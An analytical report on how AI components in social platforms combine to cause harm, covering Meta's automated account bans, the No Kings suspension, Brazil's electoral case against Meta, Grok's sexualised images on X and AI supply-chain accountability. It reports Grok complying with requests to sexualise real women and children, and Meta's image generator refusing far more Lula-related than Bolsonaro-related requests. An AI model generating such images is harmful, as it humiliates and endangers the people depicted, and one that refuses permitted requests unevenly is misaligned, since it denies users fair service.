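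Meta has also automated much of its support. The assistant that it extended worldwide in March can reset passwords, explain why Meta removed a post and set out the options for appeal. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that new account hacks fell by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the US and Canada, with the help of AI. The second increase is relative, so a 50% success rate would have risen to at least 65%. But according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. If an assistant that can act on accounts can't tell an impostor from the owner, the impostor can use it to steal the account and then break the rules from it, which may get the owner banned.

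The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, had criticised Meta's treatment of banned users before the Times report appeared. Bell (2026) reported on 4 June, in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, that the Board had "due process concerns" about how Meta handles account bans. Due process generally means that an accused person can learn the charge, answer it and get a fair decision. Reducing errors doesn't provide this by itself, because users who are still wrongly banned need a way to contest the decision. This is hard if they don't know whether a fraud classifier, a copyright check or a hacker's post led to the ban.

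Fewer employees are now available to correct such errors. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an advocacy group's critique of the changes, notes that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including some on its integrity teams, which work against abuse and disinformation. According to Dupré's account of the Guardian's report of 25 November, employees described "skeleton teams" with two thirds or even half of their former staff. They said the AI systems often take down posts they shouldn't and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules and that people can appeal.

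The unnamed employees describe a step that Meta's accuracy figures leave out, the correction of errors after they are made, though they may hear about more failures than successes. For example, if human reviewers made 10,000 errors and the company later corrected half of them, 5,000 would remain. A model that made 13% fewer errors would make 8,700, but if the company corrected only 40% of those, 5,220 would remain. Users would be slightly worse off even though the model was more accurate than the people it replaced.

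These cases can't show how common wrongful bans are. Suppose a company closed a million accounts a month. It would harm 1,000 people a month if it was wrong about one account in 1,000, and 10,000 if it was wrong about one in 100. A newspaper could find five striking examples at either error rate. The petition doesn't show how common wrongful bans are either, since people can sign it without having lost an account, and many who have lost one may never hear of it. To estimate the error rate, careful reviewers would have to judge a random sample of closed accounts again without knowing the first decision.

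### The No Kings suspension

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. The suspension came during the coalition's national day of action, which was meant to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Organisers said the account went down at about 1.30 pm New York time, at the height of the day's events, and stayed down for about 90 minutes. They did not regain full access until 5.33 pm.

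Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, called the suspension an error that day. He said automated systems had reacted to an unusual amount of posting, sharing or commenting. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that Stone gave a different explanation the next day, saying engineers had traced the suspension to the account's "reading" activity. A tool using Anthropic's AI model Claude had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at roughly four times the normal rate. Stone wrote that these requests "resembled automated bot traffic".

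If the second explanation is right, the detector correctly identified the traffic as automated, and the harm came from taking down a public page in response. On its own, the detector would have produced only an alert. Meta could have left the page visible while it slowed the requests or asked the account's operators to confirm who they were. A test that measured how much automated traffic the detector caught would have counted this case as a success.

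Meta said that the next step in the pipeline, an automated review about an hour later, found that the account should have stayed up and restored it, although administrative access took longer. That is much faster than the week the Hansons waited, and it shows that automation can correct an automated error. However, an hour offline matters far more during a protest than on an ordinary night. A rule that reacts to unusual activity is also more likely to misfire on such a day, because a group coordinating nearly 3,000 events has good reasons to read and post more than usual.

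The organisers objected that Meta had restricted the account during the demonstrations, when Instagram was a crucial way to reach supporters. They also said people had reported that some #NoKings and early-voting posts would not open or seemed suppressed across Meta's platforms. The suspension of one account can't easily explain these reports. Another component may have restricted the posts, or people who had heard about the suspension may have taken ordinary glitches for censorship.

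Outsiders can't check either of Meta's explanations. Stone's second statement did not identify the Claude tool, who was operating it or what it was doing with the account. Meta may have changed its explanation only because its engineers had examined the logs by then. But the two explanations suggest different repairs, and anyone who had relied on the first would have adjusted a posting limit that was unrelated to the suspension. The logs would show which requests came from the account, which rule they triggered and what action that rule set off in the next component.

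Meta also blamed automation for wrongly taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. The report called relying mainly on such systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

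### Lula's complaint in Brazil

The dispute in Brazil involved more components, and it went to a court that could demand answers. In October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in the second round of the presidential election. Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that algorithms and AI restrictions on Meta's platforms favoured Bolsonaro.

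One of its examples was an automatic translation that turned the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!". The Portuguese words for prisoner and president look alike, and "future president" is probably the more common phrase during an election, so a translation model could make this mistake without any political slant. If the translations were into English, as the example suggests, few Brazilian voters would have relied on them. The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts.

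On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. Meta denied any political bias. *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026) reports that the company attributed the problems to anti-fraud measures, compliance with regulations and two unrelated technical faults that affected users worldwide. The table lists the disputed components.

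| Component | Reported problem | Who reported it | Effect by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Turned "prisoner" into "president" | Lula's campaign | Readers of the translation see support instead of an insult |
| Limits on sharing | Restricted some of Lula's posts | Lula's campaign | Those posts reach fewer people |
| View counter for Reels (short videos) | Froze in more than 100 countries | Meta | The video still spreads, but its author can't see how far |
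| Tool for making advertisements from Instagram posts | Failed briefly on one day | Meta | A campaign has to make its advertisements another way |
| Image generator in Meta AI | Refused far more requests about Lula | Meta, in data filed with the court | Supporters have fewer images to post |

When these problems occur together, their causes are hard to separate. A campaign whose view counts stop rising can't tell whether people have stopped seeing its videos or the counter has failed. If the platform also limits the sharing of some posts during the same period, the campaign will see a single act of suppression, though the causes may be two unrelated faults, or a fault and a deliberate anti-fraud rule.

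The court found Meta's first response insufficient. On 19 October it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it was treating the candidates equally. *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (MercoPress, 2026) reported that the daily fine would otherwise double. Meta answered with a list of 17 measures. *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) describes one of them, a human review within two hours of any automatic block or limit on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Human review this fast is feasible for two campaigns but would be very expensive for everyone.

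Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that the errors differed by candidate, which in their view undermined Meta's explanation of technical faults. This difference is good evidence against a worldwide fault as the whole explanation, because such a fault should affect both candidates similarly. It is weaker evidence against technical causes in general, since a badly designed filter can unintentionally treat two names differently. Wallace notes that the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo found internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions compared with Bolsonaro's. According to Folha's headline, engineers spoke of technical failures. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

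Meta's image generator refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1% of requests related to Lula, according to company data reported by Macia (2026) in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Portuguese for "Electoral court fines Meta R$7.5 million for disobeying orders on campaigns"). At those rates, it would have fulfilled 75.3% of the Bolsonaro requests and 1.9% of the Lula requests, a ratio of about 40 to 1. The two groups of requests may not be fully comparable, because those related to Lula could include mockery. A safety rule that protects a sitting president more strictly than a senator could also produce a gap. Either explanation would remove the suggestion of intent, but such a safety rule would still leave Lula's supporters with fewer images.

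Lula won on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes, and on 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais. EFE reported in *La justicia de Brasil condena a Meta por dar trato desigual* (2026) that the fine was worth $1.3 million and was for unequal treatment. Macia and Maia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições*, instead say it was for disobeying the court's orders. Their account fits how the fine was calculated, at 500,000 reais a day for three days and a million a day for six.

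The judge who led the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, found that Meta had answered late and incompletely, replaced the court's deadlines with its own, submitted reports in English and made generic statements that were hard to verify. Bellizze accepted that Meta had taken steps to reduce the gap in image refusals, but said the company had not shown that it treated the candidates identically. He also said that nobody could conclude from the case that Meta had deliberately tried to tilt the election, because that would require strong proof of intent in separate proceedings. The ruling does not establish which component disadvantaged Lula or whether the restrictions changed any votes.

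Lula's campaign may now read the documents that Meta submitted to show compliance, some of them only at the court and without making copies. The judges kept the technical documents about the algorithms secret, so neither the campaign nor independent researchers can use them to look for the cause.

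## Grok's image tool inside X

In the Brazilian dispute, outsiders could not tell which of Meta's components had caused the problem. With Grok, xAI's chatbot, nobody doubts which model made the images, but it is less clear how much of the harm came from the decision to put that model in a social network's public replies.

Grok has an account on X and answers users who mention it in a reply, in the same thread, where anyone can read the exchange. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 article in which the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. The practice became widespread after a new image-editing feature launched on 29 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini two days after the launch, and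 interest rose sharply. Users asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to Briefly's excerpt from the Guardian, *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders. On 8 January X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized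 Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

### How many images Grok made

The two main estimates used different methods. Conger and colleagues, reporting for the New York Times, took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images. One model detected women and the other classified whether the image was sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexual images of women, or about 1.8 million of the total.

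The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to 3.0 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 when scaled up. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the images of children and about 1% either side of the 3.0 million.

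CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. CCDH also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not assess consent, so some of the 3 million images may show invented people or users who wanted a picture of themselves. A smaller study, reported by the Guardian, suggests that abuse was common. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Overall, the evidence suggests that Grok made between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, and that an unknown but probably large share showed real people who had not consented.

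Abuse continued after the restrictions. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could analyse 50,041 of those. A model flagged 2,643, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 of them a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. These made up 3.05% of the conversations analysed, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured.

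The difference between 65% and 3% doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions on abuse, because Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition and counted conversations instead of images. They also have no comparable data from before the restrictions.

### Model, product, distribution and moderation

A rough formula helps to separate the causes:

total harm = requests × share that Grok fulfils × average harm per image.

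The image model mainly affects the share of requests that Grok fulfils. The product affects how many people ask and who sees the result, while distribution and moderation affect how far each image spreads and how long it stays up. These factors also influence one another, because seeing a request succeed encourages others to try.

The model produced the images, including those of children, and nothing reliably stopped them before they reached the public thread.

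The product made abuse much easier. Fontana and colleagues point out that someone who wanted such an image previously had to find a tool, get a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, the photograph was often already there and Grok's answer was a public post, so a user could do all of this with one reply. The Guardian reported that users made requests in replies to women's self-portraits. The altered picture appeared beneath the original, where the woman and her followers were likely to see it. Users could also tag the person in the picture.

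The new feature and Musk's post came within two days of each other, so we can't tell how much of the fourteenfold rise in images was due to the product. Conger and colleagues report that limiting image requests to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. This is better evidence of the product's effect, because the limit didn't change what the model could draw.

The role of distribution is the least certain. X's head of product said on 6 January that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images. The version of its ranking formula that X published in August gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a like, so a thread with many angry replies might have spread further in the feed. But none of the main estimates counted views. AI-generated sexual images on X also come from other tools. Marsh writes in *Sexualized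 images on X* that the problem goes much further than Grok and that X blocked research into it by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

X first restricted the tool ten days after the feature launched, by which time Grok had posted most of the images in the estimates. Removing images after they were posted may not have helped much either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which, after three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, though it quickly removed images reported for copyright.

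The study's data lack the images from 1,436 conversations, probably because users or moderators had deleted them. Even if all 1,436 had contained abusive images that X removed, the 1,526 confirmed cases would still make up just over half of the combined total.

Moderation could also have prevented many of the cases without a better image model. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for about a fifth of the cases. If X had stopped each user after the first confirmed case, 687 of the cases (45%) would not have happened, assuming that nobody opened a new account. A platform can detect this pattern of repeat use, which an image model misses if it judges each request separately.

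### The same request in a private app

X's restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, which allows a partial comparison. Conger and colleagues found in January that both still let users generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app still undressed real people. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) ("Despite its promises, Grok continues to host non-consensual sexual deepfakes") described a Wired investigation that found dozens of such deepfakes on Grok's website, showing celebrities and an American elected official.

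The same image made in a private app can still humiliate the person pictured, who may never learn it exists or may find out when somebody uses it for blackmail. But it doesn't appear under that person's own post, and it reaches the public only if the user shares it. Other people are also less likely to copy a request they can't see.

The number of abusive images made in the app is unknown, so this comparison uses invented figures. Suppose 1,000 people would request an image if a single public reply were enough, but only 200 of them would open a separate app to make one, and 50 of those would then post it.

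| Where people use the tool | Share of requests the model refuses | Images made | Images made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Private app | None | 200 | 50 |
| Public replies | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Private app | 90% | 20 | 5 |

With these figures, moving the tool to a private app reduces public images more than a 90% refusal rate does, but the refusals prevent more images from being made. If everyone who asked in public used the app instead and posted the result, the move would not reduce the number of images made or posted.

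A comparison with Mr. Deepfakes suggests that placing Grok's image tool inside X increased the scale of the harm. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced 1.8 million images in nine days, though the comparison is loose because videos take more work than pictures.

Public replies also had an advantage because they let victims, journalists and researchers see the abuse. If the images had stayed in a private app, only xAI could have counted them. Governments in several countries began investigations within weeks.

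### Would refusals have been enough?

A model that refused to sexualise photographs of real people would have prevented this harm wherever xAI had placed it. In the formula, the total is zero if Grok fulfils none of the requests, no matter how many people ask or how fast the feed spreads its posts. Moving the tool elsewhere can't reduce the total to zero.

Several legal efforts aim to make AI providers build in safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that the British MP Jess Asato has asked the court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers may no longer put AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break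 Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and concludes that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them.

This reading is right that the main cause was a fault in the image model itself, unlike the case of the two filters that were fair separately but unfair together. Anyone who had tested the model alone with a request to undress a real person could have found the fault. Refusing all such requests would also have blocked little legitimate use, since fewer than 4% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from users who presented themselves as the person pictured.

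No model refuses every request it should. If Grok had refused 99% of the 199,612 requests on the peak day, it would still have posted about 2,000 images publicly. A failure rate that is tolerable in a private tool with few users may be far too high in a tool that posts replies on a large platform.

Whether the model refuses a request also depends on what the product passes to it. Fontana and colleagues found that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside the photograph and the earlier posts. They recommend that platforms check the whole conversation before publishing an image. X would have to build that check, even if xAI supplied a better model.

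Even if Grok refused every request for nudified images, people could still make them elsewhere and post them on X. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began.

### The European Commission's two cases

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a new investigation into Grok's deployment on X and extended a case from December 2023 to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create.

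To find a breach in the new case, the Commission must establish that X failed to do this for Grok's functions. The risks include illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission will also examine whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying functions that critically affect those risks. It can answer both questions without deciding whether the image model or the public replies did more damage.

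Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. If the Commission agrees, the omission will be strong evidence that X failed to assess the risk, but it will not show whether X sent a separate report before deployment.

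The older case already covered X's reporting and removal systems, its measures against illegal content and the risks of its recommender, according to The Decoder. In the extension, the Commission must establish whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems, including the effect of switching to Grok. It could find a breach regardless of Grok's images, because the extension concerns how X selects and orders posts.

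Both cases appear to be open in December 2026. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November, shows no preliminary findings on Grok or the recommender since January. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok that same day. Officials called the TikTok findings the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

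The list shows that the Commission accepted an action plan from X on 15 July, but Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) (French for "DSA: Brussels accepts X's corrective measures") reports that the plan concerns earlier breaches. The Commission fined X €120 million for those breaches in December 2025. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) lists them as deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient data access for researchers. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support.

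Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* noted in January that the Commission could impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments". The November list includes no interim measures against X.

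## What practitioners can see and change

Regulators deal with X as one company, but the people who build such a product usually work on one part of it and depend on models that others made or control. These downstream practitioners include engineers, product managers and trust-and-safety workers, who protect users from abuse and fraud. Interviews and workplace documents point to five limits on what they can do. They may be unable to see how another model works or to control when it changes. Their team's goals may leave out harm that appears elsewhere, they may lack data on the people harmed, and they may have no authority to stop a launch.

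A common proposal is for developers to publish a fuller report (often called a model card) on each model's purpose, training and known weaknesses. This helps with some of these limits much more than with others.

Much of the evidence comes from two studies. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Their projects included machine translation, body scanning and virtual-reality services for the defence industry, so the findings may not all apply to social media. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) reports on work inside a large audio-streaming platform, which is much closer to a social media feed. Teams there completed 107 impact assessments, which are questionnaires about the harm a system might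 do and what prevents the team from testing it. The researchers also interviewed eight engineers, product leaders and staff who coordinated the work. The assessments record what employees of one company suspected about their own systems, which is weaker evidence than measured harm.

### No view of other people's models

Engineers build large software as modules, self-contained parts whose inner workings other teams don't need to know. This lets people specialise and can make faults easier to repair. Widder and Nafus found that it also lets engineers treat harm as someone else's responsibility, even though most readily accepted that harm could happen. One participant had assembled a translation demonstration from existing open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had made it, and he thought the client who deployed the service was responsible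 for any bias. Both positions are defensible, but if the client assumes that the supplier has checked for bias, neither of them will check.

Ashar and colleagues found that even teams at the same platform could not always anticipate harm, because they could not see how the systems before and after their own fitted together. Some had inherited old systems in a reorganisation and knew little about the code or its place in the product. One model at the platform made compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks. Later ranking could not bring back the artists this rule excluded, just as ranking on a feed cannot bring back posts that retrieval left out.

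When an AI supply chain spans several companies, developers usually know their direct suppliers but not their suppliers' suppliers. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a chain as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow to anything built from it. If two suppliers have used the same data without the developer's knowledge, the finished product may be overconfident on cases that resemble that data. A platform that buys two moderation models as independent checks on each other faces the same risk, because both models may have been built from the same data.

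A better report on each model would help, especially if it listed what the developers built the model from. But information can lose accuracy as companies pass it along. *AI Supply Chains* examines how this happens in the first of its two case studies.

A company may have to explain each decision its software makes, even when the software relies on other companies' models. A popular way to explain a decision is to make many small changes to the inputs, record how the output changes, and fit a straight-line approximation. The slope for each input shows how much that input matters. A developer who can't test a supplier's model this way has to multiply the supplier's slopes by their own, as in the chain rule of calculus.

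Suppose a supplier's model adds 2 points to a spam score for each link in a post, and the platform's model moves the post down 3 places for each point. Each link then moves the post down 6 places. If both companies overestimate these effects by 10%, combining their explanations gives 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26 places, 21% too high. With five steps, each overestimated by 10%, the result would be 61% too high.

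Real errors vary in direction and partly cancel out, so Hopkins, Cen and colleagues worked with the expected squared error. For a straight chain of *d* models, they prove that

error at the end ≤ *C*^(*d* − 1) × error at the start + *D* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d* − 2)).

The constants *C* and *D* depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs, how many inputs they have and how noisy the explanations are. If *C* is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

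In one experiment, researchers built chains of small neural networks on artificial data and compared the combined explanations with ones made by testing the whole chain at once. The two diverged more as the chains became longer or as each model drew on more suppliers. Someone who followed a combined explanation to reverse a decision would also have to change more about their case than someone who followed the direct explanation. The experiment shows the direction of the effect, but its size in a real product could be quite different.

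More accurate explanations from every supplier would help, and longer chains need more accurate ones. Access to the suppliers' models would help more, because the last developer could then test the whole chain. However, producing one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and suppliers may charge for each query.

### No control over updates

OpenAI offers a free service that scores text and images for harmful content. In the service's instructions, *Moderation*, the company says it plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Developers who read this know the model will change, but not when or how the change will affect their product.

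Suppose a newspaper's website receives 10,000 comments a day, of which 200 are abusive. It hides every comment that a supplier's toxicity model scores at 0.8 or above. The supplier then replaces the model without notice. The new model is better at telling abusive comments from acceptable ones, but it gives most comments higher scores.

| Model | Threshold | Abusive comments hidden (of 200) | Acceptable comments hidden (of 9,800) |
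|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.8 | 160 | 98 |
| New | 0.8 | 190 | 490 |
| New | 0.9 | 170 | 49 |

The site now hides five times as many acceptable comments, although the model has improved. With a threshold of 0.9, the site would do better than before on both counts. But nobody at the newspaper has changed anything, so its engineers may look for a fault in their own code or conclude that readers have become ruder.

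They would at least notice that something had changed, because hidden comments rise from 258 a day to 680. They could miss a narrower change. Suppose the update raises scores only for comments in one dialect, which account for 200 of the acceptable comments, and the site now hides 40 of these instead of 2. The daily total rises from 258 to 296, which a busy news day could easily cause. A higher threshold would keep some of those 40 comments visible, but it would also let through more abuse from people who don't use the dialect.

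The engineers could catch both changes by scoring the same few thousand comments every day. Since the comments stay the same, a sudden shift in their scores suggests that the supplier changed something. The check takes little work, but it covers only the kinds of comment that somebody thought to include.

A better report on the model would help a great deal with the first update if it arrived in advance and showed how the scores had changed. The newspaper would still have to choose a new threshold to suit its own readers. For the second update, the report would need to include separate results for the dialect.

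A supplier can also withdraw a model. Perspective API, the Google toxicity service that scored lowest on hateful sentences in Fasching and Lelkes's comparison, closes on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with moving to another service. Sites that use the API must find a replacement and set new thresholds, and a fuller report on the old model would save them little of this work.

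### Choices made before the product exists

Developers can build products by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further for a new task. In the second case study of *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues examine whether a fairness rule imposed on the base model affects what these developers can achieve.

The researchers used pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race. They trained base models under three definitions of fairness, each at several strengths, and then fine-tuned them, sometimes under different rules. In all, they trained more than 10,000 models.

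Developers who fine-tuned the base model could undo its fairness rule, but the stronger that rule was, the more accuracy they had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The base model's rule also affected this trade-off more than the rule the developers chose themselves.

The accompanying theorem offers a possible explanation. It treats fine-tuning as changing how much weight the model gives to features the base model has already learned. If a base model has learned to ignore differences between dialects, it is harder to fine-tune it to recognise that a word is friendly in one dialect and insulting in another. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues stress that this isn't an argument against fairness rules, since imposing none would also have consequences later. The theorem uses a simplified model and the experiment uses one set of bird pictures, so neither can show how large the effect is in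 a commercial moderation model.

A report disclosing the base model's fairness rule would help a team that had not yet chosen a base model. A team that had already built its product would also learn why it was struggling, but would have to start again with another base model to fix the problem.

### Who can repair a fault

Hopkins also led *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on supply chains, which examines what people can do after something has gone wrong. It analyzes the interests and power of each party in an invented hospital case and uses no interviews.

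In the case, one company sells software that transcribes what doctors dictate, and another sells a model that uses patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first company updates its software, which improves transcription overall but makes it worse on a few medical terms for doctors with certain accents. The errors enter the records, the sepsis model underestimates some patients' risk, and several hospitals cancel their contracts with the sepsis company, which may not know that the transcription company exists.

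| Response | Meaning | Who could provide it in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stop the harm | Hospitals, by dropping a product, or the sepsis company, by ignoring dictated notes |
| Repair | Correct the fault | Mainly the transcription company |
| Reparation | Compensate for the harm | Whichever company the injured party can show was responsible |
| Prevention | Avoid a repetition | All of them, by agreeing to test updates before release |

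Affected companies can stop the harm but usually can't correct its cause. In a competitive market, a hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but this achieves little if the new model uses the same faulty records. Getting compensation is even harder, because someone has to trace the fault first and the transcription company has no commercial reason to help. A report on the sepsis model wouldn't reveal the fault, because its makers had not changed it, and a report on the new transcription software would help only if it gave results by accent and reached somebody who knew that a sepsis model used the records.

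The Hansons were in a weaker position than these hospitals, because after their failed appeal they had no way to make Meta find or correct the fault.

### Goals set for each team

A team that finds the cause of a problem may still be unable to get it fixed. At the streaming platform, Ashar and colleagues found that downstream teams often struggled to influence what upstream teams worked on. Upstream teams had their own targets, and the harm appeared in other teams' products. Teams also lacked the time and engineers to test their own systems, and other commitments tended to come before work on reducing harm until the company made that work an organisation-wide priority.

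Separate figures for each part of a pipeline can also mislead the managers who set the goals. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five six-hour workshops with 43 trust-and-safety experts, held between March 2024 and January 2025, each on one area such as child safety or scams. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which hosted the workshops. Each area had only one group of experts, so the results aren't representative of the field. The main finding was that generative AI helps both attackers and defenders. One expert on hate and harassment feared that managers would misread the results of automation. If a model handles blatant hate speech and people handle the coded kind, a spreadsheet will show a cheap model catching the worst posts and expensive people reviewing borderline ones.

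Suppose a platform has 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones. The model decides the easy cases and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 18 errors. Human reviewers decide the hard cases and get 20% wrong, which is 20 errors. The reviewers appear ten times worse, so a manager gives everything to the model. If the model gets 45% of the hard cases wrong, total errors rise from 38 to 63. The model might instead be better than people at hard cases, but the manager can find out only by giving both the same hard cases.

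Some of the experts looked forward to models taking over routine decisions. Another pointed out that easy cases help train moderators and reinforce a community's rules, benefits that an error rate doesn't measure.

Managers also tend to set measurable goals, and most published measures assess only the model or its output. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 research papers and found 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model and 42.6% its output, with some overlap. Few covered interactions between parts of a system, and most of those that covered a full system measured its energy use or emissions. The review found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced.

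Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for judging the result. A team may therefore know that its model's error rates for two groups differ by four percentage points and still not know whether to act. Teams at the streaming platform reported the same difficulty. The review mostly covers papers published before September 2023, and companies may have better unpublished measures.

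A fuller report on one model would help the manager in the example if it separated easy cases from hard ones. But an upstream team would still have no reason to spend a month on a fault that affects only another team, unless someone responsible for both teams changed their goals.

### No data on the people harmed

Teams at the streaming platform often lacked the data to test for harm or doubted its quality. Some couldn't tell whether a model did badly in certain regions because the training data included too few people from those regions. Listeners in new markets were likely to get worse recommendations because the company knew little about their tastes, and this lack of data also made the problem harder to measure.

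In moderation, the missing data often concerns the circumstances of a message. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, asked 18 people to imagine a phone keyboard that warns users before they send something toxic. The participants were five moderators, four experts on online abuse, five interaction design researchers, and four people who had sent harmful messages they later regretted. Each group met in its own online workshop between December 2021 and January 2022.

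Participants said that the same words could be harmless or abusive depending on who sent them and where. An insult may be affectionate between friends but not from a stranger. Two participants thought a classifier should not treat "men are trash" and "women are trash" alike, because the second draws on a long history of misogyny. Others thought the number of senders matters, since messages that aren't hateful individually can do great harm if hundreds of people send them to the same person.

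If 300 people each send the same person a message that scores 0.3 for toxicity, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 will pass all 300. The classifier may have scored every message correctly. To recognise the attack, the platform has to count the messages each person receives, and the classifier's developers may never see that count. Current language models can judge a whole conversation, but only if another component supplies it.

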